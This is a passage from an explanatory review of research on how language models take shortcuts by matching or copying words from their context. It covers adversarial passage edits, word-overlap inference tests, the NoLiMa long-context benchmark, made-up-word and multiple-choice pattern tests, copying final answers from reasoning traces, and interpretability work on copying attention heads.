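One study used pairs of items built from SQuAD. For one dataset, the researchers chose questions that shared at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence. They paraphrased that sentence by translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English, and kept paraphrases with an overlap of at most 25%. The shortcut version of each passage contains both sentences, and the hard version contains only the paraphrase. A second dataset tests a different shortcut. Its easy passages contain only one candidate answer of the right type,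 such as a single date for a "when" question, so a model can answer without understanding the rest.

Lai and colleagues trained two older models, BiDAF and BERT-base, varying the share of shortcut questions in the training data from 0% to 90%. On the second dataset, BiDAF scored 69% on hard questions after training only on hard ones, but 55% when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. Its score on shortcut questions changed little. The other combinations of model and dataset showed similar trends. BERT also learned shortcut questions sooner, reaching an F1 of 90% on them after 250 training steps, compared with 350 for the hard versions.

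Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of shortcut questions hinders models from learning harder skills. But the training sets were all the same size, so the one with 90% shortcut questions had only about 630 hard questions instead of 6,306. Part of the fall in hard-question scores may reflect having fewer hard questions to learn from. Bad paraphrases probably don't explain the fall. Four of 40 sampled hard questions were unanswerable, but such questions would lower the score whatever the training mixture.

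Both models learned the task from a few thousand examples. Large language models learn mainly from general text, so the experiment gives a plausible reason why they might match words but doesn't measure whether they do.

### Edits written by another model

Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit passages from SQuAD and the news dataset NewsQA. GPT-4 added a distractor that answered a similar question, and sometimes lengthened that distractor. It also reworded the text near the right answer to reduce the overlap with the question, and put extra words between the answer and the nearest word from the question. At most steps, the researchers kept the version that misled GPT-3.5 most. They then checked the results by hand and discarded 110 of the 600 passages because the edits had affected the right answer.

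The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the reference answer.

| Model | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.6 | 75.7 | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.4 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 48.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 86.2 | 72.0 | 38.3 | 34.6 |

GPT-3.5's performance dropped the most, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected the edits that misled it. GPT-4 also failed on passages it had edited itself.

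As a control, Levy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to extend each SQuAD passage and rephrase the answer sentence, with no instructions about shortcuts. GPT-4's score at answering questions about the passages fell from 95.9% to 85.8%, about half the drop seen with the targeted edits. So about half of GPT-4's loss on SQuAD could come from longer or reworded text in general. The other half is better evidence of word matching, although it may be partly due to the targeted edits having been selected by testing them on GPT-3.5.

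The paper gives a figure of 16.7% for GPT-4's wrong answers that came from the distractor, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all the passages or only of the wrong answers. Distractors account for most of the wrong answers if it is a share of the passages, but only one in six if it is a share of the wrong answers.

The researchers repeated the procedure with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its score on SQuAD passages fell from 94.3% to 73.6%, and they concluded that the weakness is unlikely to shrink as models improve. Two versions of the same model, released three months apart, are too little evidence to support that conclusion, and we can't infer from these results how today's models would do.

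### Word overlap between two sentences

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models on a task with much shorter texts. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, the premise "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains the exact phrase "the senators contacted the artists", but it doesn't imply that the senators contacted anyone.

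Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, includes 3,000 pairs in which the hypothesis is a run of words from the premise. The hypothesis follows in half of them. A model that relies entirely on overlap would get every pair of that kind right and every other pair wrong. These are some of the accuracies with three solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Standard test | Overlap, hypothesis follows | Overlap, hypothesis doesn't follow |
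|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 77.9% | 94.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.7% | 91.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 57.8% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 35.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The models in the bottom two rows score almost the same on the overlap pairs, but probably for different reasons. The standard test has three balanced labels, so a model that always gave the same label would score about 33%. ChatGLM3-6B scored just above that, so it may have answered "follows" to almost everything, whatever the overlap. Llama 2 did much better on the standard test, so its near-total failure on the last column is stronger evidence of word matching.

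When Yuan and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy in the last column rose from 3.1% to 54.0%, while GPT-4's fell from 71.3% to 66.0%. GPT-4 handled simpler word overlap well, though. It almost never took "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" to imply that the actor encouraged the lawyer. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

### NoLiMa

Words shared with the question also help a model find the relevant sentence in a long document. The usual test, called needle-in-a-haystack, hides a sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. The question often repeats the needle's words, so a model can find it by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), short for "no literal matching", introduced a version without this help.

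One of their needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To recognise the needle, a model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, which adds another step. Modarressi and colleagues call these one-hop and two-hop questions.

They measured overlap with ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words. Their questions scored about 0.07 against the relevant text, compared with about 0.9 in an ordinary needle test. They built the haystacks from book snippets and filtered out words that might mislead a model and passages that might supply a second right answer. For each text length, they combined 58 question-needle pairs with five haystacks and 26 needle positions, for a total of 7,540 tests.

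The researchers tested 13 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Short texts | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% |

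The short texts control for background knowledge. GPT-4o answered almost every question about them correctly, so it had learned where the opera house is and could draw the inference. Its high score also shows that few of the questions are ambiguous, at least without a long text around them.

In a second control, Modarressi and colleagues restored the word match by asking Llama 3.3 70B directly which character lived next to the Semper Opera House. Its accuracy stayed close to perfect at 32,000 tokens. The needle and the length were the same, so length alone can't explain the low scores on the ordinary questions. Extra length can still matter, since Du and colleagues found that it can lower accuracy when a model has all the evidence. But the direct question is easier both because it helps the model find the needle and because it removes the need to connect the opera house with Dresden.

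The researchers also listed candidate names as answer options, which gave the model a name to match with the needle without revealing the connection to Dresden. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from having fewer possible answers.

In the experiment closest to Jia and Liang's, the researchers added a sentence that contained the question's keyword, such as "Dresden", but was irrelevant to the answer. This reduced GPT-4o's effective length, which they define as the longest text at which a model keeps 85% of its short-text score, from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

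This last result is the study's best evidence that matching words can mislead a model. The main NoLiMa scores instead show that models have trouble finding a sentence when no words match. That difficulty isn't in itself a copy-paste shortcut, since using shared words to search a text is reasonable when they lead to the right place.

Written reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from nearly perfect on short texts to about 31% at 32,000 tokens.

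### Newer models on NoLiMa

Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. It scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined similarly, from 94.7% at 250 tokens to 45.6% at 32,000. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000.

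Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues tested several newer models in October 2026 for *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026). They used two of NoLiMa's needle groups, in which a character is vegan or lactose intolerant. The one-hop question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod. The needle stays in the same place for both, so any difference between the scores must come from the question.

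The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 when the models replied with only an answer. The longer text has 500,000 characters, or about 120,000 tokens.

| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 500,000 | Two-hop, 10,000 | Two-hop, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
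| o3-mini | 14 | 7 | 11 | 3 |

In texts of a million characters, GPT-5 answered all 16 one-hop questions and 15 of the two-hop ones. So at least one fairly recent model can find these needles in texts this long without relying on word matches.

But the result doesn't mean that GPT-5 has solved NoLiMa, because the two needle groups are evidently easier than the full set. GPT-4o got 14 or more right in every column, although it averaged only 69.7% in the original study at about a quarter of the length. Each cell also has only 16 questions, so a difference of one or two answers means little. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any that Banerjee and colleagues tested.

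Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem to fail for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 does worse on both kinds of question as the text gets longer, which suggests it has trouble finding the needle. Gemini 3 Flash misses five two-hop questions even in a short text and does no worse in the long one. It may not make the connection unless it writes out its reasoning. Some questions are also debatable. For example, a lactose-intolerant person can drink a cappuccino made with oat milk.

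### Missing knowledge or a missed connection

Banerjee and colleagues supplied the background knowledge by adding a second sentence to the text, such as one explaining that brandade is a fish dish made with salted cod. GLM-5.2, an open model, then answered 79% of the two-hop questions correctly. Without the extra sentence, it had averaged 54% on texts of up to 100,000 characters.

The added sentence supplies the fact, but it also restores a word match by repeating "brandade" from the question, so this result only suggests that GLM-5.2 lacked the knowledge. The sentence also names a character, and if that is the right character, a model could answer by finding "brandade" and copying the name. A cleaner control would give the fact without a name and put it in the instructions, so that the model didn't have to find it.

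A further version added a false fact, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, and told models to answer only from the text. The correct answer is then that a vegan can't eat falafel, even if the model knows otherwise. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as interference from what the models already know. But the false sentences don't include a character's name, so some of the drop could be because those sentences gave the models no name to copy.

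The researchers also found that, when models had to cite the line that supported the answer, asking for up to three sentences of reasoning as well raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on two-hop questions but only 2.2 points on one-hop questions. The prompt supplied no new facts, so many of the failures must have come from models not using knowledge they had. When a model writes "brandade contains fish", that may also make the needle easier to find, because "fish" is closer to "vegan" than "brandade" is.

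Pal and colleagues found that hints could help even when there was little text to search. Adding category definitions based on the needles' keywords to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 250 tokens from 81.2% to 91.3%. Most of the model's errors at that length probably came from missing the connection, since the text was only a few paragraphs long. The hints came from the test's own answers, so an ordinary user couldn't produce them.

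### Failing to find the passage

Asking for citations can help distinguish a failed search from a failed inference. If a model cites the right line but gives the wrong answer, it found the passage. If it gives the right answer but cites the wrong line, it may have guessed or used the right passage without citing it.

When the text contained both the needle and the added fact, Gemini 3 Flash cited each of them more than 99% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 cited the needle in 64.6% of cases and the added fact in 21.4%. Sonnet may have processed the added fact but not cited it, even though the instructions required this, because it could answer without a line about what a cappuccino contains.

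Other experiments change how a model searches without giving it new knowledge. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* describes a method that uses the question to adjust how a model represents word positions. At 4,000 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5%, so the model must already have contained the knowledge needed for the extra correct answers.

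The kind of irrelevant text in the context also affects scores. *UNREAL* (2026) compared two kinds of distractor passage on NoLiMa, always including the right passage. Distractors retrieved by a search for the question lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as the number increased. Length can't explain this difference, which may come from the retrieved passages' resemblance to the question.

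The bottleneck in the title of Banerjee and colleagues' study is a different kind of retrieval, done by a separate search program. Many assistants use such a program to select passages, and the model sees only those. The main evidence comes from questions about news articles that need two to four facts to answer. Ten retrieved passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

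With those ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions, Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the models received every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others, they answered 86%, 82% and 78%. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the search program had to look through all 609 articles, while the second condition guaranteed that the models received the evidence. The result fits Modarressi and colleagues' finding that models have trouble searching long texts by themselves, since both a search program and a model can miss a passage.

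Banerjee and colleagues also tested search programs on the NoLiMa texts. They ranked the 5,671 lines of a million-character text by relevance to the question and counted how many top-ranked lines they had to keep to include the needed evidence in every case.

| Search method | One-hop | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 307 | 1,061 |
| Embeddings (compare meaning) | 104 | 920 |
| Embeddings, then a model that reorders the results | 1 | 149 |

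These are worst-case figures, so one difficult question can determine the count. They still confirm that the needles are hard to find by matching words, and that the evidence for the one-hop questions is clear enough for a good ranking model to put it first every time.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, found a similar advantage using signals inside the answering model. They let Llama-3.1-8B reread only 2,048 tokens of each NoLiMa text and compared ways of choosing those tokens. On 8,000-token texts, choosing them with the model's retrieval heads, the parts of its attention that locate evidence, scored 24.2 points higher than choosing them with BM25 and about the same as reading the whole text.

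## Experiments on copying from examples and from earlier reasoning steps

When a model fails on an edited passage, it may have copied from the distractor, missed the right sentence or failed to connect two facts. Some experiments make the cause clearer by using tasks where copying and reasoning lead to different answers. Their material is artificial (invented words, random questions, altered arithmetic), so they are better at showing how models copy than how often models copy in ordinary use.

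### The made-up-word test

The prompt in Yang and colleagues' made-up-word test, described earlier, shows three of the four possible combinations of endings and asks for the fourth. For "big many wug", following the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example, "zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um".

Every prompt uses new words and endings, so a model can't have memorised the answer. The main measure compares the probabilities of the two words:

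P(copy) = *p*(copied word) / (*p*(copied word) + *p*(correct word))

If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.06 and "wug-or-nak" 0.02, P(copy) is 0.75. P(copy) leaves out the remaining 0.92 probability of the model writing something else. The researchers therefore also checked how often the correct word outranked the three other combinations of endings (25% by chance) and what the models wrote when they answered freely.

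As noted earlier, six of the 17 models clearly favoured the copied word and eight the correct one. The other three fell between. These are some of the results:

| Model | P(copy) | Correct word ranks first | Writes correct word | Writes copied word | Writes only one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% | 83% |
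| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 4% |

Despite its high P(copy), Pythia-410M wrote the copied word on only 13% of prompts, and more often stopped after one ending. OLMo-2-7B wrote the correct word less than a third of the time, even though its P(copy) was low.

Size doesn't explain the split, because Pythia-12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B doesn't. Five of the six copying models belong to the Pythia family, which was trained on only 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2-7B still favoured the copied word at about that point in its own training, so the amount of training may matter more than size. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE-1B-7B never stopped favouring the copied word over 5 trillion tokens of training.

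The format of the test also affects the results. Replacing the endings with short codes lowered Pythia-2.8B's P(copy) from 0.73 to 0.38, so a model that copies in one version of the task can favour the correct answer in another. In a version based on Southern Quechua nouns, the models did much worse with ordinary spelling than with spelling that kept each suffix as a separate token. Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from trouble with splitting words into parts.

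### Blocking attention to part of the prompt

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier words when computing the next one. Yang and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but blocked attention to chosen words in it at the point where the model writes its answer. If blocking a word changes the answer, the model was using that word.

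With the full prompt, Pythia-2.8B gave the copied word about 8 times the probability of the correct word. When the researchers blocked "-um" in the closest example, the correct word became about 13 times as likely as the copied one. (The paper reports these as average log-probability differences of −2.1 and +2.6.) Blocking unrelated lines made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the wrong answer came from the closest example.

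Qwen3-8B favoured the correct word by several thousand to one. Blocking "many", the word in the question that requires "-nak", reversed this to about 4.5 to 1 for the copied word. Without "many", the input doesn't indicate which word is correct, so a model with no tendency to copy should rate the two about equally rather than favour the copied one. Qwen3-8B apparently has the same tendency to copy as Pythia, but the question normally has a stronger effect.

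Another experiment indicates that even the copying models respond to what the question asks for, but can rarely produce a combination that the prompt hasn't shown. The researchers ran a second prompt that asked for the other value (for example, "one" instead of "many") and transferred the model's internal state at that word into the first run. The three Pythia models in this experiment wrote the newly requested combination correctly 59% to 69% of the time when the prompt had already shown it, but at most 8% of the time when it hadn't, compared with 91% for Qwen3-8B.

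### The order of events in training

The developers of OLMo-2-7B saved copies of the model throughout training, so Yang and colleagues could test when each part of the skill appeared. The figures below come from curves fitted to the results, except for the switch of control.

| Event | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word, such as "wug" | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 76 billion |
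| Writes combinations shown in the prompt at least half the time | 224 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 338 billion |
| The question affects the answer more than the closest example does | between 336 and 630 billion |
| Ranks the correct new combination first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the correct new combination at least 15% of the time | 3.6 trillion |

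The researchers call the fifth event the switch of control. They blocked the closest example's ending and the requested value in turn and compared how much each changed the odds between the two words. The switch came long before accuracy rose above chance, which happened at 1.8 trillion tokens in a repeat of the test with new prompts. A benchmark that counted only right answers would have shown no progress during that time.

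Part of the delay comes from how the researchers scored the models. The switch involves only the correct word and the copied one, but for an answer to count as accurate, the correct word must also beat two other combinations. At 630 billion tokens, the correct and copied words were about equally likely, so the model could easily still score below chance.

The order also isn't universal. Two other training runs, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, clearly followed it, but in an older OLMo run the balance kept shifting back and forth until after accuracy had started to rise. In the version with codes, OLMo-2-7B's switch and its rise in accuracy came at about the same time. Pythia-1.4B, trained directly on the task, passed 90% accuracy within 50 steps, with no long delay after the switch. The gap between reading the question and answering it correctly therefore seems to depend on the training text and isn't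 a necessary stage.

### Suppressing copying or practising the task

If a model could answer correctly but copies instead, stopping the copying should lead it to give the correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested this by training SmolLM2-360M further on ordinary text while penalising ten of its attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) for attending to the closest example's ending. These were the heads that did most to favour the copied word. The share of their attention that went to the ending fell from about a third to less than 1%.

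The copied and correct words ended up almost equally likely, with a P(copy) of 0.56 and 0.57 in two runs, but the model never wrote the correct word. The penalty weakened one source of the wrong answer but did not teach the model to join two endings. The researchers also found that no small set of heads accounted for most of the closest example's effect, so that example could still influence the answer through other parts of the model.

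Training on practice examples worked much better. The researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B on a billion tokens, replacing 3% of the ordinary text with synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked for combinations of them. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to less than 0.01, and the model wrote the correct word 99% of the time, compared with 1% without the synthetic documents. Adding real passages that defined a term and later used it made no difference, so reading definitions wasn't enough. The synthetic documents also required the model to predict an answer that depended on those definitions.

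The model doesn't need to train on unseen combinations. In a variant tested on SmolLM2-360M, every combination tested in a document had already appeared there on another word. Training on these documents worked about as well as training on documents with unseen combinations. This is a little surprising, because a model could find the right endings in the matching example. Yang and colleagues conclude that the important part of the training is repeatedly using a question to look up temporary meanings.

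However, the improvement was narrow. The synthetic documents had the same general form as the test, though with different words and endings. After similar training, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 91% and 100% on the made-up words, but they didn't reliably improve on other tasks that involve combining parts. OLMo-2-7B's score fell by 17 to 22 percentage points on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate short commands into sequences of actions.

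The researchers also trained SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that a language model had written from real documents. Each exercise defined a label or rule and then asked a question about it. This training had the opposite pattern of results. The model became better at sorting texts into categories with made-up names, by 17.6 points on one dataset and 3.7 on another, but its results on the made-up-word test didn't change. Both experiments suggest that training a model to use its prompt in one way won't necessarily stop it from copying in another.

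### Pruning neurons linked to copying errors

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) had more success with suppression in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*. They start with a prompt such as "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", where the numbers count vowels, so the answer is 3. They call it a copying error if the model gives a wrong answer that appears in the examples, here 2 or 5.

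Some errors will meet this definition by accident. The vowel counts in the study ranged from 1 to 8, so a model that picked a wrong number at random would repeat one of the two example answers about 29% of the time. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also make such an error by misreading the pattern.

The researchers used 300 of these vowel-counting prompts to score individual neurons with integrated gradients. This method raises a neuron's weights from zero to their trained values in 20 steps and adds up how much this shifts probability between the correct answer and the example answers. They then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, trying between 1% and 10% of a layer's neurons at a time. They kept the setting that gave the best accuracy on 100 more vowel-counting prompts and applied it unchanged to other tasks.

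One of those tasks was converting letters to capitals. The results for OPT-350M, a small model from 2022, were:

| Examples in the prompt | Original model | After pruning | After pruning random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| 2 | 72% | 87% | 72% |
| 3 | 85% | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The gains carried over to most of the 18 main tasks, which is impressive for a method that chose neurons using only vowel counting. Pruning random neurons didn't help OPT-350M, but it raised GPT2-Small's one-example score from 24% to 34%. Targeted pruning raised that score to 53%, so some of GPT2-Small's gain may not depend on which neurons are removed.

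Larger models gained less from pruning. Llama-3-8B, the largest model Ali and colleagues tested, improved by at most three points in any category of ICLEval, a broader test of learning from examples. Two of these categories measure *correct* copying, and pruning slightly improved those scores too. If the neurons simply caused copying, removing them should have lowered those scores. The neurons may instead contribute to choosing the wrong thing to copy, or interfere with learning from examples more generally.

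The tasks differ in an important way, which helps explain why the study seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that suppressing copying didn't produce the right answer. OPT-350M could already capitalise letters, scoring 92% with four examples, and pruning helped it do so with only one. SmolLM2-360M showed no sign of being able to build the missing word, so the penalty had no existing skill to uncover.

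Adding examples can make a model less accurate. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports that one small image model's accuracy fell from 94% with no examples to 38% with 64, although the model still gave valid labels. This drop alone doesn't show that the model copied labels from the examples.

### Using the pattern of example answers

A model can also copy the position of the right answer from multiple-choice examples. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested this in *ABCD* with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 meaningless questions. Each question is a string of 5 to 20 random words with four options of one to six random words each, and the researchers chose the "right" option at random. The wording of these options contains no clues like those that produced the high choices-only scores described earlier, so a model should score about 25%.

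The prompt also included five solved examples. In the main test, the correct option had the same position in every example and in the question itself, so if the five example answers were all C, the answer to the question was also C. Copying therefore gives the correct answer, and any score well above 25% must come from something other than the questions' meaning.

Nowak and colleagues compared the usual format, in which the model replies with a letter, with one in which every option has a dash in front of it and the model has to write out its choice. They tested 13 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are the average scores for five of them:

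| Model | Letters | Dashes and written-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 54% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 27% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40% | 30% |

GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning contained explicit references to the example answers. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not, but the model still scored far above chance. The dashes made the pattern harder to use but didn't remove it, because the right option was still in the same place each time.

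Following the pattern is reasonable here, since a person who had to answer a meaningless question after five answers of C would probably choose C too. NonsenseQA therefore shows that a model can use the pattern, but not that it would do so when it could answer the question properly.

The researchers also tested models on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. They compared the original order of the options with versions in which the right answer had the same position in the examples and the question. Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy rose from 63.9% to an average of 88.9%, so the pattern strongly affected its answers to real questions. When the options were marked with dashes and the answers were written out, the difference was only about one percentage point.

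Most models changed far less, with nine of the 13 gaining no more than about three points from the pattern on CommonsenseQA. Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which scored 95% on the nonsense questions, rose only from 84.0% to 86.7%, although following the pattern would have corrected nearly all its remaining errors. It evidently relied mainly on the questions when they made sense. Ordinary benchmarks would also show a smaller effect, because the correct answers in their examples aren't normally all in the same position.

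### Reading the answer from the end of a trace

A model's own reasoning becomes part of its context, so the model can also copy its final answer from there. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied this with GSM8K arithmetic problems and three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Liu began the model's reply with a worked solution and the marker that precedes the final answer, then had the model write only that answer. This separates reading out an answer from writing the reasoning.

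Suppose the problem is to find the total price of six pens at $4 each and three pads at $5 each. A correct solution is "6 × 4 = 24. 3 × 5 = 15. 24 + 15 = 39." Liu used three versions of each solution:

- In the first, every number changes, including the answer: "7 × 5 = 31. 4 × 6 = 19. 31 + 19 = 50."
- The second changes the working but keeps the right answer: "7 × 5 = 31. 4 × 6 = 19. 31 + 19 = 39."
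- The third is the original solution.

The table shows accuracy on problems that each model had originally solved.

| Version | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers changed | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Working changed, right answer kept | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Original solution | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

Incorrect reasoning steps made almost no difference as long as the correct answer was present. Gemma often failed even with the original solution, because it didn't handle the inserted text well, so its results are less reliable.

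This doesn't yet show a shortcut, because copying the conclusion is a sensible way to finish a written solution. A person who had to state the solution's answer would also say 39, even if the working contained mistakes. The models also had no chance to check the steps in writing.

Liu also had the models solve 500 problems with no inserted text. Their final answers matched the last number in their traces 96% to 97% of the time, and their wrong answers did so 90.5% to 95.7% of the time. Liu argues that a model that computed its answer and then wrote it down would spread its errors over other numbers in the trace. That doesn't follow, because a model that miscalculates a total will normally write the wrong total last and then report it. Either copying or honest reporting would produce these matches, so the altered solutions are the better evidence.

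### The wrong-number test

To separate the two, Liu left the correct solution in place and added a sentence with a wrong number, such as "Therefore, the answer is 45" after a solution that reached 72. When the wrong number was one away from the right answer, Qwen and Llama each gave it 95% of the time. When it was a random number of the same length, Qwen gave it 88% of the time and Llama 87%. On a subset of 196 problems where it handled the inserted text properly, Gemma gave the wrong number only 12% to 19% of the time.

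The wording around the number matters a great deal. Liu repeated the test with the same wrong numbers in different phrases and counted how often the models gave them as the answer:

| Text after the correct solution | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is" and the number | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be" and the number | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
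| "Note:" and the number | 20.6% | 33.9% |

So the models are much more likely to copy a number when the text presents it as the answer, and don't simply copy whichever number comes last. Some of this copying could come from treating a sentence that begins "But wait" as a correction, though a model that used the correct working would have had good reason to reject it.

The position of the answer also matters. Liu shuffled the steps of a correct solution. When the step with the answer came first, Qwen was right 61% of the time and Llama 67%. When that step came last and the others were still shuffled, Qwen was right 99% of the time and Llama 96%. The order of the other steps hardly mattered, which helps explain why earlier studies found that models could still answer after researchers scrambled their reasoning.

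### What happens when the number is removed

Liu tested whether the models could use the working by keeping the correct steps and changing or removing the final number. In the pens example, with the final number removed, the model would see "6 × 4 = 24. 3 × 5 = 15." and have to add the two totals itself. Another version replaced the ending with "The answer is determined by the steps above."

| What the model saw | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
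|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Cut-off steps and a closing sentence without a number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

Removing the wrong number raised accuracy by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 10 for Llama and 5 for Gemma. The models could finish some of these calculations but failed when a wrong number came at the end, which is the study's clearest case of copying instead of reasoning. Gemma did much better with the closing sentence, so the abrupt ending without it may have hidden part of Gemma's ability.

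Copying displaced only a modest skill. In about three quarters of the problems, one operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence would give the answer. Qwen got 45% of these right and 23% of the rest. Most answers were still wrong after the number to copy was removed, partly because the models had to answer immediately, without writing the missing step. As in the pruning study, removing what the model could copy helped only where it could already do the task.

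Gemma gave the wrong number 57% of the time when that number replaced the right answer, but only 12% to 19% of the time when the right answer also appeared in the solution. The two tests used different sets of problems, but the gap suggests that Gemma often copied one of the available numbers instead of working the answer out again.

### Larger models and other tasks

These results don't show that the models' own traces are useless. Qwen solved 67% of the problems when it wrote its own solution, but when it had to answer those solved problems without one, it got only 10.6% right. It may well do the calculation while it writes the trace and then copy the result. Liu makes no claim about that calculation.

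The results matter for tests that judge a reasoning trace by changing its steps. If the right answer remains at the end of the trace, the model's answer may stay the same, and the researcher might conclude that the model couldn't use the steps. Removing the final number as well would show whether it could. Someone who checks only the steps could also miss a wrong final number that determines the model's answer.

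Larger models copied wrong numbers much less often. Qwen2.5-7B copied them 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the number. Llama-3.1-8B also lost about 20 points when Liu changed the working but kept the right answer, a change that had almost no effect on the 1-billion-parameter version. The larger model's answer seems to depend partly on whether the steps support the conclusion. These are only two models, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than either.

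Training a small model to reason at length helped less than using a larger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, still copied the wrong number 71% of the time.

Liu also tried two tasks without arithmetic, in which the model had to work out an order from clues or keep track of objects as people swapped them. Shuffling the steps reduced accuracy much more on these tasks than on arithmetic. Qwen fell from 89.5% to 39.5% on the ordering task, close to the 33% it would get by guessing. On arithmetic, it had kept about two thirds of the benefit of its reasoning. The new tasks have no final number to copy, which fits Liu's explanation. But they also depend more on the order of events, especially when objects change hands, so shuffling could destroy information that a model needs even if it never copies.

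## The attention heads that copy and the training that forms them

The experiments in the last section changed a model's input and measured its output. With open models, researchers can also inspect the computation in between, and they have found specific parts that copy text from the context. They can switch these parts off to see what each one contributes, and change the training to find out why they form.

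### The induction circuit

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in its context and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head scores every token so far for relevance, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and adds in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. If one earlier token gets a weight of 0.9, nearly everything the head adds comes from that token. Training determines what counts as relevant and which information the head passes on.

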